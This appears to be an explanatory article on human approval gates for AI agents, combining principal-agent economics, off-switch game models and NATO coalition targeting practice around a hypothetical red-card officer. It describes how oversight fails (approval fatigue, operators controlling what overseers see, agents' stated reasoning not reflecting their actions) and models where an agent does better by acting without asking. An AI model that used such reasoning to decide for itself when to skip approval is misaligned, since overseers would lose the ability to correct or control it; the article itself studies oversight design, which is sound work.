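# Human approval of AI agents' actions when the overseer cannot verify the operator's choices

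## What is an approval gate, and why might an overseer be unable to check what it approves?

An approval gate is a point at which a proposed action stops until someone with the right to refuse it gives an answer. For example, a bank may hold a large transfer until a second employee signs off, and a builder may have to wait for an inspector before pouring a foundation. Developers now build approval gates into AI agents, which are AI systems that use tools to take actions such as running commands, sending messages, or directing equipment. An agent with a gate drafts the command or message, shows it to a person, and waits.

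An approval gate helps only to the extent that the approver can tell a good proposal from a bad one. The building inspector can, because the trench is open and she knows what a sound one looks like. Many people who approve an AI agent's actions are less able to, because whoever prepared the proposal knows far more about it than they do, and they cannot learn enough to catch up before they have to answer.

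### The parties, and the choices they make

Three parties meet at the gate. The overseer is the person, organisation or nation whose approval the action needs and who may refuse it. The operator is the person, organisation or nation that runs the agent and normally knows most about it. The AI agent proposes the action and, after approval, carries it out. (The word "operator" has a narrower use elsewhere. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, give the name to a user who does most of the work and calls on the agent for help.)

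The people an action affects may belong to none of these groups. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (Zhu and Cai, 2026), a critical review of research on agents, distinguishes them from whoever delegates the task, since they can suffer the consequences without having granted any authority or run anything. An overseer sometimes represents them, as a government represents its citizens, but often nobody at the gate does.

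One person can also be both operator and overseer. A programmer who sets a coding agent to work on her software is its operator, and she is also its overseer when it asks permission to run a command. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) centres its argument on this double role. In this case the agent has more information than the programmer, because it has processed files she has not opened and the output of commands she did not watch. It also produces changes faster than she can read them. She may therefore approve a command whose effect she does not understand, even though nobody is hiding anything from her.

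Any proposal involves at least four choices, and an overseer's consent to one of them is little evidence of consent to the others.

The goal defines what the agent should achieve but usually places few limits on how. *Governing AI Agents* (2025), a legal study, gives the example of a user who tells an agent to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail platform within a few months. The instruction does not specify which platform the agent may use, which customers it may approach, or how it may market to them.

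The operator also chooses the model and data, and this choice covers more than the model's name. Zhu and Cai treat an agent as a configured system made up of a model, a "harness" (the software around the model that supplies instructions, tools, memory and credentials), the environment in which the agent acts, and the party that delegates authority to it. A change to the harness can change the agent's behaviour even if the model stays the same. An overseer who accepted an agent last month may therefore be dealing with a different one today under the same name.

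The plan is the series of steps the agent intends to take to reach the goal. For an overseas holiday, these would include comparing destinations, booking flights and accommodation, and getting a visa. An action is a single step, such as one booking or one command. Approving the plan and approving each action catch different mistakes. As Zhu and Cai point out, someone who approves a high-level plan cannot catch an error in the details of a later command, while someone who sees every command may miss the one that matters among hundreds. Someone who approves bookings one at a time may also find each one reasonable and never notice that the itinerary makes no sense.

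### A hypothetical officer

Suppose a small country has joined a military operation led by a much larger ally. One of its officers sits in the ally's headquarters, and she must approve any mission before it can use her country's aircraft. Coalitions already have such officers, called red card holders. The ally plans missions with an AI agent that its own staff set up. About twelve times an hour, a proposal appears on her screen for her to approve or refuse. One reads, "Two of your aircraft to strike this building at 14:20; the building stores rockets; confidence 0.91."

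| Choice | Who made it | What reaches the officer |
|---|---|---|
| Goal: stop rocket fire on a port | The ally's commander | A general statement at the start of the operation |
| Model and data: which model, which sensors and reports, which instructions | The ally's staff and a contractor | Nothing |
| Plan: which sites to strike over three days, and in what order | The agent, with the ally's planners | Nothing |
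| Action: one strike on one building | The agent | A two-line summary and a score |

She cannot interpret the score, though it looks like the most useful thing on the screen. It may mean that 91 of every 100 similar proposals in the past were right, or it may be a number that the model generated along with the rest of the text. Only the ally's records of past proposals and their outcomes could settle that. She also doesn't know whether the score refers to the claim that the building holds rockets, that the aircraft will hit it, or that no civilians are inside. A proposal could deserve 0.91 for the claim about rockets and a much lower score for the claim about civilians.

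### Approving, supervising, and having no part

Approving a system's actions is one of several roles an overseer can have. Military writers usually distinguish three, and an opinion article in The Cipher Brief gives the standard definitions. With a human "in the loop", a system can select targets and apply force only after a person authorises it. With a human "on the loop", the system acts without authorisation while a person supervises and can override it. With a human "out of the loop", the system acts without human authorisation, supervision or intervention.

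The loop metaphor leaves the boundaries between human positions unclear, so Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, replace it with a causal test. A person is in the loop if the process cannot produce an effective decision without her contribution. She is on the loop if the process produces decisions by default and she can prevent, change or override them. They compare being in the loop to a gate and being on the loop to a switch.

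In practice, whether a system has an approval gate depends on what happens when the person does nothing. Baum and Laux take two neighbouring steps from a well-known scale of automation. On one, the computer carries out its suggestion if the human approves. On the next, the human has a limited time to veto before the computer goes ahead. The scale presents this as one step more authority for the machine, but it also means that doing nothing allows the action instead of blocking it. If the officer leaves her desk for ten minutes, a gate holds every proposal until she returns, while under a veto window two strikes go ahead with her country's aircraft while she is away.

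A compulsory signature is still a gate by this test, however routine it has become, because nothing happens without it. A supervisor who watches closely and rightly leaves everything alone does not operate a gate, because she has not caused any of the outputs, though she would have stopped a bad one. The same person can also hold different positions towards different parts of one machine. In Baum and Laux's example of a self-driving car, a human confirms each lane change, can override the choice of route, and cannot intervene in an emergency stop because it is over too quickly. She can only adjust the braking thresholds beforehand. That resembles advance consent, in which an overseer approves a defined class of actions, within stated limits, before any of them comes up.

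Feng and colleagues similarly distinguish between approvers and observers of AI agents. An approver hears from the agent only when the agent cannot continue alone, for instance because it needs a password or a signature on a consequential action. An observer has little involvement. They can read the activity logs and shut everything down with an emergency switch, but cannot otherwise steer the agent.

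Feng and colleagues also note that an approver depends on something to sort the consequential actions from the rest. A fixed list will miss cases that its author did not foresee, and if the agent does the sorting, the better-informed party decides what the overseer sees. If the agent asks for approval only after it has done something irreversible, Zhu and Cai call the exchange notification rather than control.

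Baum and Laux say that the right causal position is typically necessary for effective oversight but not sufficient. The overseer also needs authority, which the officer has, as well as information and the capacity to use it.

### Three obstacles to checking

Economists have long studied a problem similar to hers, in which a principal hands a task to an agent who usually has better information. "Agent" here has its older meaning of anyone who acts on another's behalf, such as an employee or a lawyer. In 1976, Jensen and Meckling identified three costs of this arrangement: what the principal spends on monitoring, what the agent spends on giving assurances, and the loss that remains because the agent's decisions still differ from those the principal would have made.

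*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives three sources for that remaining loss when the agent is an AI. The principal cannot fully specify the objective. The agent acts on material, such as a vendor's web page, that the principal never sees and might have rejected. And the principal sees results, such as forty orders, but not the actions and reasoning behind them, a problem economists call hidden action.

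The officer is in a weaker position than most principals. Her country did not choose the ally's agent, does not pay for it and cannot rewrite its instructions. A principal who distrusts an agent can offer a bonus or hire someone else, but she can only approve or reject what appears on the screen. To decide well, she would have to verify the proposal, which means establishing from evidence she can judge that it is accurately described. Three things can prevent that.

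Sometimes the overseer has no access to the evidence, most obviously because it is secret. The claim about rockets may rest on an intercepted phone call, and the ally will not play the recording because it would reveal whose calls it can intercept. Commercial ownership can have the same effect, as when a city office must approve the decisions of a vendor's agent but the vendor treats the model and its training data as trade secrets.

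With AI agents, the operator may lack the evidence too. Mitchell and colleagues note that even a simple question, such as why an agent chose one tool over another, can be impossible to answer in practice, and that an agent's written reasoning may not reflect what drove its actions. The ally could give the officer every log and still be unable to show her why the agent picked that building.

An overseer can also have all the evidence but lack the skill to judge it. *Governing AI Agents* describes a company that hires an outside engineer and cannot tell whether the engineer met the safety standards. The company's managers may have the drawings but be unable to understand them. The economist Kenneth Arrow wrote that people choose an agent for its specialised knowledge, and therefore "the principal can never hope completely to check the agent's performance".

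An overseer who lacks the skill to check a proposal is also less able to refuse it. *Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025) notes that in public administration, agents with far more expertise than their principals can become hard to override. If an official feels that something is wrong with a proposal but cannot say what, she is in a weak position against a party that can explain every detail. The gap in expertise can also open suddenly, as when an experienced programmer's agent writes in a language she has never used.

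The remaining obstacle is time, which even an expert with full access may lack. An agent may change three hundred files in an hour when a careful programmer can read thirty. The officer receives twelve proposals an hour, which gives her five minutes for each. If a proper check takes one analyst forty minutes, she would need eight analysts working without a break to keep up. The Cipher Brief's article describes the result, in which a human is in the loop in name but there are more targets than anyone could review. Overseers also become less attentive as requests accumulate, an effect known as approval fatigue.

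### Why one remedy is not enough

The obstacles overlap a little. An expert reads faster than a novice, for example, so skill partly makes up for a lack of time. But a remedy for one obstacle usually doesn't reduce the others, and it can make them worse.

If the ally agreed to show the officer the recording, six hours of drone video and the agent's full log, she would still have only five minutes to review them. She also does not speak the language on the recording and has no training in reading aerial images. If her government sent her a first-rate image analyst but the ally had not cleared him to see the video, he would read the same two lines that she does. If the ally slowed down and sent one proposal a day, she would have all day to study a summary that takes ten seconds to read, and the rockets might move in the meantime.

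The overseer could reduce the number of requests by approving whole classes of action beforehand. This would ease the time pressure on her but would not improve her access or skill. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* describes the tradeoff in Jensen and Meckling's terms. Giving the agent wider rights lowers monitoring costs, because the principal reviews less, but raises the residual loss, because more actions can go wrong.

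The agent could write the officer a plain explanation that she could read in five minutes without specialist knowledge and that contained no secrets. This would make the proposal easier to understand, but she would still be taking the ally's word for the rockets. Zhu and Cai list several requirements that must be met for a request to lead to a good outcome: the system interprets the request correctly, the person who made it has the authority to do so, each action is permissible under current conditions, the environment behaves as the plan assumed, and someone observes the result and its side effects. They write that a fluent explanation from the agent verifies none of these.

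Which remedy is worthwhile depends on what prevents the overseer from checking, and that differs from one gate to the next. The officer needs the evidence first, because without it neither an analyst nor more time would help her much. The programmer with the coding agent can already open every file, so a fuller display of the agent's log would repeat information she already has and take time she lacks.

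## What is a veto worth to someone who cannot tell good proposals from bad?

Suppose the ally withholds its evidence, no analyst arrives, and the officer keeps receiving twelve proposals an hour. She can still refuse any of them. The value of that right to her country depends on how many proposals are harmful, how much harm they would do, and whether she refuses harmful ones more often than harmless ones.

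### The value of reviewing

Compare a gate with no gate, where every proposal goes ahead. Let p be the share of proposals that are harmful and H the harm that refusing one of them avoids. The detection rate, d, is the share of harmful proposals that the overseer refuses, so reviewing avoids p·d·H of harm per proposal on average. She also refuses some harmless proposals. The false alarm rate, f, is the share of harmless proposals that she refuses, and each wrong refusal loses a benefit B, which costs (1 − p)·f·B on average. Reviewing a proposal costs c whatever she decides. The value of the gate per proposal is therefore:

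p·d·H − (1 − p)·f·B − c

For the programmer whose coding agent asks permission for each command, suppose that one command in a hundred would do damage, that blocking a harmless command costs her $10 in lost work, and that reading a request takes 10 cents' worth of her time. She is a weak reviewer who refuses 14% of the harmful commands and 3% of the harmless ones. Researchers have measured such rates for people who approve agents' actions, but the figures here are illustrative. The table shows her average gain per command, compared with approving everything unread.

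| Policy | A harmful command does $500 of damage | A harmful command does $5,000 of damage |
|---|---|---|
| Approve everything unread | $0 | $0 |
| Weak reviewer | +$0.30 | +$6.60 |
| Refuse everything unread | −$4.90 | +$40.10 |
| Perfect reviewer | +$4.90 | +$49.90 |

If a harmful command does $500 of damage, weak review is worth having. It prevents 70 cents of damage per command and costs her about 30 cents in wrong refusals and 10 cents in reading time. But her approval is poor evidence that a command is safe. Out of 1,000 commands, 10 are harmful, and she stops 1.4 of them on average while blocking about 30 good ones. A command she approves still has a 0.89% chance of being harmful, compared with 1% before review.

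If the damage is $5,000, weak review still beats having no gate, but refusing everything is about six times better. With these rates, reviewing is the best of her three options only if the damage is between about $284 and $1,105. She should approve without reading if the damage is lower and refuse without reading if it is higher.

Instead of refusing everything, the overseer can refuse one class of command at a time. She may be unable to tell whether a particular deletion is safe but still know that deletions can do serious damage, so she could refuse all deletions and approve every command that only reads a file. She would need to know how much damage each class of command can do and recognise which class a command belongs to, which is easier than judging each command. This fails if the operator can label a deletion as something else.

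She also needs to know p, and she may not. If 3 commands in 100 were harmful instead of 1, refusing everything would gain $5.30 per command even at $500 of damage per harmful command. The operator often holds the records that would show what p is.

### A reviewer who cannot discriminate

If the overseer refuses harmful and harmless proposals at the same rate, d equals f and the formula becomes:

f·[pH − (1 − p)B] − c

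The bracketed term is the gain from refusing everything. If it is positive, she should refuse every proposal, and if it is negative, she should refuse none. A reviewer who refuses 14% of proposals at random gets 14% of that gain or loss, and also spends effort on reviewing. So review adds nothing, and she only has to decide whether pH exceeds (1 − p)B.

A high refusal rate doesn't make a veto useful if the reviewer refuses good proposals as often as bad ones. A reviewer who refuses 40% of each would do better to approve everything or refuse everything. The red card holder is in nearly the same position. The two lines on her screen are the same whether the building holds rockets or the ally has mistaken a bakery for a depot, so they can't help her refuse mistaken strikes more often than sound ones.

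### When the operator reacts to the gate

The formula treats p as fixed, but the operator chooses what to propose and may choose differently once proposals need approval. Suppose a contractor runs the agent and sends its commands to the programmer for approval. He may take less care because he expects her to catch his mistakes. She lets through 86% of the harmful commands, so if the harmful share rises from 1% to about 1.16%, her review no longer reduces the damage at all.

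Garfagnini, Ottaviani and Norman Sørensen (2014), in *Accept or Reject?*, describe how this loss of care can arise. They compare an expert who has sole authority to accept a project with one whose vote to accept takes effect only if a second person agrees. The expert with sole authority is more cautious because no one else can reject a project he accepts.

The contractor may also become more careful. If he drops half of his harmful commands before submitting them, because he doesn't want to be seen proposing them, the gate is worth about $2.45 per command instead of 30 cents when a harmful command does $500 of damage. Nearly all of that value comes from the harmful commands he never submitted to the programmer.

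Economists have reached different conclusions about whether a veto is better than delegation. *Authority and Communication in Organizations* (Dessein, 2002) found that keeping a veto usually leaves a principal worse off than handing the decision to a better-informed agent, unless their interests conflict severely. *Delegation versus Veto in Organizational Games of Strategic Communication* (Marino, 2007) found that when the agent proposes the size of an investment, a veto is better if it makes him drop low-quality proposals he would otherwise have carried out, and if such proposals are likely enough. Judging a particular gate therefore requires knowing what the operator would have done without it, which the overseer cannot learn from refusals alone.

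### Formal and real authority

In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, Aghion and Tirole (1997) explain why a person with formal authority (the right to decide) may have little real authority (effective control over decisions).

In their model, a superior and a subordinate choose among projects whose value neither knows at the start. Each spends effort on finding out, and each learns either everything or nothing. The superior becomes informed with probability E and the subordinate with probability e. If she is informed, she picks the project she likes best, which is worth B to her. If only he is informed, he recommends the project he likes best, which is worth αB to her on average, where α measures how far their interests agree. Her expected payoff, before the cost of her effort, is:

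E·B + (1 − E)·e·α·B

If she is uninformed, she accepts his recommendation, because picking a project blindly might be disastrous and his project is worth something to her as long as α is above zero. Suppose she is informed 20% of the time and he is informed 80% of the time. She then decides in 20% of cases, his choice goes through in 64%, and nothing happens in the remaining 16%. She always has formal authority, but she has real authority in 20% of cases.

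Aghion and Tirole's model describes the officer's position well, except in two respects. The superior in the model can replace the subordinate's project with her own, while the officer can only refuse. The model also assumes that the subordinate's favourite project never leaves the superior worse off than doing nothing, but a strike on the wrong building would be worse than no strike.

They discuss that second assumption in a footnote. If one of the projects would harm the superior, she can use her authority even when she knows nothing, by refusing until the subordinate discloses information that rules out the harmful project and then accepting whatever he recommends. This works only if the information is "hard", meaning that she can verify it once he shows it to her. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* separates models of this kind, in which people can withhold information but cannot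 lie, from models in which people can say anything without penalty and nobody can check it. The officer could likewise refuse any strike unless the ally proves that the building is not a home. But if the ally withholds proof to protect its sources, she will refuse good strikes along with bad ones, and her false alarm rate will rise.

The right to refuse can also reduce what the overseer learns. Aghion and Tirole show that a subordinate whose interests differ enough from his superior's withholds information that would help her investigate, because she might then overrule him. In their basic model, a subordinate whom she cannot overrule has no reason to do this, although they doubt that this would hold in richer versions. If their interests are close, the superior's authority can encourage the subordinate to share more.

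More checking also has a drawback. In their model, the subordinate puts less effort into finding good projects when his superior is more likely to overrule him. They contrast this with models of monitoring, in which everyone knows beforehand what counts as misconduct, such as embezzlement. In those models, more checking makes people behave better. A gate for AI agents can involve both situations. A rule against deleting backups resembles the embezzlement case. When the ally's staff search for the right building among hundreds, frequent refusals may give them less reason to search carefully.

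### Advice from an expert with an interest

The officer might ask the ally how good the target is. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, studied this kind of advice, in which a better-informed sender reports to a receiver whose decision affects them both. They found that the sender divides the range of possibilities into intervals and in effect reports only which interval the truth lies in.

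Suppose, for example, that a mission needs some share of the small country's aircraft, between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. Only the ally knows the need. The officer wants to contribute exactly that share, but the ally wants her to contribute 0.1 more. If she believed exact figures, the ally would add 0.1 to each one and she would learn to subtract it, so exact figures would not stay credible. The ally can still credibly report whether the need is below or above 0.3, and she contributes 0.15 if it is below and 0.65 if it is above. When the need is exactly 0.3, the ally wants 0.4, which is equally far from both contributions, so it has no reason to misreport a need on either side of 0.3. No finer division is credible when the ally's bias, the extra share it wants, is 0.1. With a bias of 0.25 or more, its reports carry no information at all.

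This model fits a decision about how much to contribute better than it fits an approval gate, where the overseer can only accept or refuse. Garfagnini and colleagues analysed that narrower choice. Their adviser is biased because he gains something extra when a good project goes ahead, and the approver has no information of her own. If the odds favoured acceptance before he spoke, she always follows his advice. If they favoured refusal, she follows it only when his bias is small, and otherwise always refuses. Whenever she follows the advice, the outcome is the same as if he had made the decision alone.

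An approver who depends entirely on the operator's word ends up either accepting the operator's decisions or refusing everything. But Garfagnini and colleagues found that an approver with some information of her own, even if it is imperfect, does better by hearing the recommendation and keeping the final decision than by handing it over.

They also assume that a bad project harms the adviser as much as the approver. That is optimistic in the officer's case, because her government may fall if its aircraft hit a bakery, while the ally's probably won't.

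### An agent that wants what the overseer wants

An agent might avoid an approval gate even without a conflict of interest. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models a robot that tries to do what is best for a human but is unsure what that is. The robot can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait while the human decides whether to allow it.

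Suppose a robot thinks an action has a 90% chance of being worth 10 to a human and a 10% chance of costing her 50. Acting at once is worth 4 on average, and switching off is worth 0. If the human knows the action's true value and decides rationally, waiting for her decision is worth 9, because she stops the action only when it would hurt her. So a robot that is uncertain about her preferences has a reason to let her decide. If her decision is unrelated to the action's value, waiting is never worth more than the better of acting and switching off. For example, if she decides by tossing a coin, waiting is worth 2 on average, which is less than the 4 from acting at once.

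The gate formula also gives the robot's gain from asking, without the review cost because asking is free in the model. Whenever acting at once beats switching off, the robot gains p·d·H − (1 − p)·f·B by asking. If the human refuses 14% of harmful actions and 3% of harmless ones, waiting is worth 4.43, which is 0.43 more than acting at once. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone. It would be irresponsible to show the child an off switch, because the car knows what it should do and the toddler would be a poor judge of any problem.

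In their model the human knows everything relevant that the robot knows. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, dropped that assumption. In one of their examples, a human wants to delete some files. Only she knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and only the AI agent knows whether the deletion code suits the old version or the new one. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these payoffs for both of them:

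| | Code for the old version | Code for the new version |
|---|---|---|
| Computer runs 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Computer runs 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the agent always asks, the human approves on version 2.0 and refuses on 1.0, and the average payoff is 1. The average payoff rises to 1.75 if the agent runs old-version code without asking and asks only about new-version code, because the human can then tell from being asked which code the agent has. So even an agent that completely shares the goals of a perfectly rational human can do best by sometimes acting without asking.

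Garber and colleagues also prove, more generally, that the agent can do as well as possible without ever asking if the human knows nothing relevant that the agent doesn't. If the agent knows nothing relevant beyond what the human knows, it can always ask and still do as well as possible. Between these extremes, improving the human's information can make the best agent ask less often. In a variant with three versions, the agent always asks a human who knows only the first digit of her version number, but it asks a human who knows the full number about only one of the two kinds of code.

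An agent that can tell the human everything it has observed can always leave the decision to them without loss. A two-line summary conveys far less than that, and Garber and colleagues show that allowing slightly more communication can even make the best agent ask the human less often.

These results have an important limit as a guide to gates, because they assume a single decision, free and rational human feedback, and goals that both sides share exactly. Under those assumptions, skipping the gate is the right thing to do. Garber and colleagues point out that the shared payoff may leave out some of what the human cares about. An overseer who worries about that should not let the agent decide when to ask, because even a well-meaning agent would often conclude that asking an uninformed human is pointless.

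### What a veto does without verification

An overseer who can verify nothing still gets several things from the right to refuse, each under its own conditions.

The officer can withhold consent. A blocking veto stops the action, while a withholding veto removes only the overseer's own forces, territory or systems, and others may still carry the action out. If the ally sends its own aircraft after the officer refuses, the people in the building are no safer. For her country, H then covers only the consequences of having taken part, such as legal liability and the anger of its voters, though those may be reason enough to refuse.

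Refusing or postponing an answer also causes delay, which helps if information may arrive in the meantime, for example if a drone is due over the building in an hour. In Aghion and Tirole's model, a superior should stop investigating and accept a proposal when the profit lost by waiting a little longer equals the chance of learning something in that time multiplied by what she would gain from overruling the subordinate. She checks less when the decision is more urgent, and accepts without checking if she trusts the subordinate enough. Aghion and Tirole also suggest, without modeling it formally, that a subordinate with an unwelcome project might submit it late to leave less time for scrutiny, in which case lateness would be a warning sign.

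A veto gives the overseer bargaining power because the operator needs her approval and may not know what she will accept. Kartik, Kleiner and Van Weelden (2019), in *Delegation in Veto Bargaining*, show that a proposer in this position gains by offering a menu of options instead of a single proposal. The ally might offer the officer a strike now or a strike at night, when the street is empty. She can get this choice without knowing anything about the target, as long as the ally is unsure what she will accept. If it learns that she approves everything, it has no reason to offer her a choice.

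The right to refuse also makes the overseer responsible, since after a bad outcome there is a record of who could have stopped it. Aghion and Tirole describe a view in the legal literature that a principal with direct power to intervene should share liability when the agent cannot pay for the damage. They add that more and more legal specialists want liability to reflect real authority, so that directors or parent companies would be more liable if they oversee fewer activities. By that reasoning, an officer who handles twelve proposals an hour would bear less blame than one who handles one a day. Sharing blame can also do harm, because an operator who can point to the officer's signature has less to lose from a bad proposal and may take less care.

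Finally, a veto can deter the operator from proposing things that would look bad later. An overseer who can't judge a proposal today may learn what happened through an audit or a newspaper, and an operator who expects that may not submit it. For this to work, the truth has to come out often enough, and the operator has to lose something when it does, such as the contract. The veto also deters only proposals the operator could not defend afterwards, so a harmful one with good paperwork may still be submitted. Deterrence is hard to see from outside, because an overseer who never refuses may be approving everything without judging it, or the operator may have stopped sending her bad proposals. Aghion and Tirole raise this problem for measuring real authority by how often superiors overrule their subordinates, and warn that the count must allow for projects subordinates never proposed because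 they knew they would not be approved.

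## How do allied forces approve or refuse each other's operations?

Allied nations have asked for each other's consent to operations, and sometimes refused it, for decades. The officer who receives twelve proposals an hour holds one form of this right to refuse, and under normal procedure her decision comes near the end of a process that takes several days. NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine for Joint Targeting* (2021) describes that process for the alliance's commanders. Doctrine sets out how staffs should work, so it is good evidence of who holds which right but weak evidence of how carefully anyone uses it. The example below again uses the building that stores rockets, but people do the planning instead of an AI agent.

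### From a suspected building to a nation's aircraft

The process starts with the North Atlantic Council, a political body where every NATO member has a seat. It approves "target sets" (broad groups of things the force may attack, such as an enemy's missile forces), the rules of engagement, and the level of civilian harm that commanders may risk.

The building enters the system when a nation or one of the force's own headquarters submits it as a candidate. Analysts identify, locate, and describe it, and establish what it does and why that matters. They then work out how losing it would affect the enemy and how the enemy might compensate. Intelligence staff at least one level above the joint commander, who runs the whole operation, coordinate a check on the accuracy of this work.

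A board under the joint commander, with operations, intelligence and legal staff, validates the target. It checks whether attacking the target would serve the commander's objectives and comply with the law and the rules of engagement, and whether the sources are credible. A valid target goes on the joint target list, or on a restricted list if something limits when or how the force may attack it. Places that law or policy protects go on a separate no-strike list.

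Before a validated building can be attacked, planners must measure its exact coordinates, choose a weapon, and estimate how many civilians the strike might kill or injure. The estimate will be higher for a large bomb at 14:20, when the street is full, than for a small one at night. If the estimate exceeds the commander's limit, the decision goes up to NATO's supreme commander in Europe, and in some cases to the Council. Otherwise the commander puts the building on a prioritised list, which is a formal order to attack it.

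Lawyers advise throughout, but they don't all apply the same rules. NATO's targeting doctrine tells commanders that if they doubt whether a normally civilian object is contributing to military action, they should presume that it is not. The United States recorded a reservation to this sentence because, in its view, customary law contains no such presumption. Two lawyers could therefore agree on every fact about a building and still disagree about whether to treat it as civilian.

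The target then goes to the air headquarters. NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine for Air and Space Operations* (2026) describes a planning cycle of about 72 hours, in which staff match weapons to targets, allocate aircraft, and issue an air tasking order that normally lists every mission for a 24-hour period. The officer becomes involved when the planners assign two of her country's aircraft to the building.

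A nation can start checking a planned strike before its officer has to approve or refuse it. NATO's targeting doctrine recommends that national representatives see any proposed or agreed target list at the level where they work. A country with enough analysts could use these lists to examine the strike for days beforehand.

Other strikes leave much less time. In "dynamic" targeting, the force attacks something it found too late for the planned cycle, and the air headquarters may redirect aircraft already in flight. NATO's air doctrine requires the headquarters to coordinate such changes with the nations concerned, but the officer may have only minutes, as she does with the twelve proposals. Air & Space Forces Magazine quoted Lieutenant General John Hesterman, a US air commander, on the same difference in the campaign against the Islamic State (ISIS). He said that the pilot on a planned strike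 has permission before take-off, and that no one needs to approve a strike on an enemy who is firing on coalition forces.

### The red card team's decision

Teams of red card holders developed over two decades of air campaigns by NATO and US-led coalitions. *Optimizing Coalition Air Warfare* (Jacobsen and Saugmann, 2019) draws on interviews with members of Danish teams. A central US headquarters assigns jets from different countries to targets, and a country's team must approve before that country's jet strikes. The paper describes the team as part of the package that a country sends with its jets, along with the mechanics.

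NATO removed the term "red card holder" from its targeting doctrine in 2021 and replaced it with "national approval authority". Its 2026 air doctrine uses the old term again, in a footnote, and says that a representative with authority to veto missions should accompany any forces a nation places under NATO command.

The officer and her legal and intelligence advisers ask whether they are allowed to carry out the strike, whether they want to, and whether they can do it with the means available.

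Whether an officer may approve an ally's operation depends on the mandate from the officer's own government and on how their country interprets international law. *Understanding the Challenge of Legal Interoperability in Coalition Operations* (Goddard, 2017) explains that close allies can give different answers because they may have signed different treaties or may interpret the same rule differently. For instance, the United States counts objects that help sustain an enemy's war effort, including some economic ones, as military targets, and many of its allies do not. An oil depot could then be a lawful target for American aircraft but not for an ally's.

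Allies may also agree on a rule but apply it differently to the facts. The law requires commanders to weigh a strike's expected military advantage against the expected harm to civilians, and Goddard notes that officers with different training and experience can reach very different conclusions. Countries also face different consequences if an international body later rules against them. The European Court of Human Rights can issue binding judgments against its member states, while the findings of the UN's Human Rights Committee do not formally bind a state.

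The country may not want to carry out a strike even if it is lawful. The target might be beside a shrine, or the government might have promised its parliament to stay out of that city. The officer can often decide this without knowing any of the ally's secrets, because it depends on her own country's politics.

Whether a country's jets can carry out an ally's planned strike depends on the aircraft and their weapons. If the casualty estimate assumed a small bomb and the jets carry only large ones, the country's representative should refuse, even if the target is lawful and her government would welcome the strike. She is well placed to judge this because her own country has the facts about the jets.

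All three answers are based on the assumption that the building stores rockets. Goddard writes that a red card holder needs imagery and other intelligence to make an informed decision. Access to target lists does not provide this intelligence, and an ally may not share the raw intelligence, as the Netherlands learned after its aircraft struck Hawija and Mosul in 2015.

According to Goddard, the coalition commander and the red card holders usually consider a target in parallel. This saves time, but each may assume the other has examined the doubtful part of the file. A red card holder may also lack the authority to decide. Under NATO's targeting doctrine, if a strike's expected harm to civilians exceeds the limit a nation has set for its red card holder, the holder refers the strike to the government at home.

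### What a red card stops

A nation that uses its red card withholds its own forces from a strike, but the strike may go ahead without them. Under NATO's targeting doctrine, the national approval authority can "veto their respective nation's participation" in particular activities and operations. Jacobsen and Saugmann likewise describe teams that each approve only their own country's jets, and Goddard describes red card holders as representing the states whose people and equipment the mission might use.

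On 31 October 2016, seven countries took part in a coalition strike on an ISIS weapons facility at Al Haditha in Iraq, so a refusal by one would have left six.

Countries accept this limit partly because a state is generally legally responsible for what its own armed forces do and, with some exceptions, not for what its partners' forces do. An officer who keeps her country's aircraft on the ground therefore removes most of the country's legal risk, even if a partner bombs the target.

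Keeping a veto also helps keep responsibility with the country that holds it. Goddard discusses *Jaloud v. Netherlands*, a case about Dutch troops in Iraq who were under the operational control of a British headquarters. The European Court of Human Rights held the Netherlands responsible for the troops because it had kept full command of them and its own rules on the use of force. Goddard doubts that any state would realistically give up enough control to escape responsibility for its forces.

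The limit changes when refusing does less harm than approving. Suppose a mistaken strike does 100 units of harm, 80 to the people in the building and 20 to the officer's country, and losing a sound strike does 10 units of harm to the coalition. Suppose also that the officer cannot tell good proposals from bad. If she could block strikes altogether, refusing everything would do less harm than approving everything if more than about 9% of proposals were mistaken.

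Now suppose that she holds a red card and that the ally sends its own aircraft nine times out of ten when she refuses. A refusal then spares the people in the building only one time in ten, so it avoids 28 units of harm on average instead of 100. A wrong refusal does 1 unit of harm instead of 10. Refusing everything is therefore better once more than about 3.4% of proposals are mistaken. An officer who cannot check the ally's evidence can refuse more readily when others can replace her aircraft, although each refusal achieves less.

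This leaves out the ally's annoyance. If her country loses 3 units of goodwill with each refusal, the threshold rises to about 14%, which is higher than for the blocking veto. A small country that depends on its ally for protection may consider that loss much larger, and then its officer will approve strikes that she would refuse on the evidence alone.

A withholding veto can also work like a blocking one if nobody else can supply what the nation withholds. NATO lacks some of the automated tools for measuring coordinates, choosing weapons and estimating civilian harm, and according to its targeting doctrine, it relies on nations for this work. A country that does these calculations for others could hold up a strike even if none of its own aircraft were taking part.

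### Consent from the whole alliance

NATO members also have a veto, but they hold it at the top of the process. The Council decides by consensus, so one government can prevent the alliance from approving a target set. That government would be deciding about a category of targets, such as missile forces, long before anyone nominates the officer's building.

NATO often uses a "silence procedure" for such decisions. The secretary general circulates a proposal with a deadline, and it passes unless a member objects in time. In February 2003, France and Belgium, with German support, objected to a proposal to begin planning the defence of Turkey before the invasion of Iraq. The other members got around France's veto by moving the matter to the Defence Planning Committee, where France did not sit, and reached agreement there within a week.

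Coalitions outside NATO may have no equivalent of the Council. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Changing the Rules of Engagement* reported that the coalition against ISIS had moved the authority to accept the risk of civilian casualties in a strike from the head of US Central Command to the commander of the coalition's task force or his deputy. After such a change, a red card holder may receive the same kind of proposal with the risk accepted by a less senior commander.

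### Standing refusals

With a national caveat, a country refuses a class of missions before anyone proposes one. It might bar its aircraft from flying outside one province or from striking buildings in cities. Coalition planners know about the restriction and assign such missions to someone else, so the country's officer never has to refuse them.

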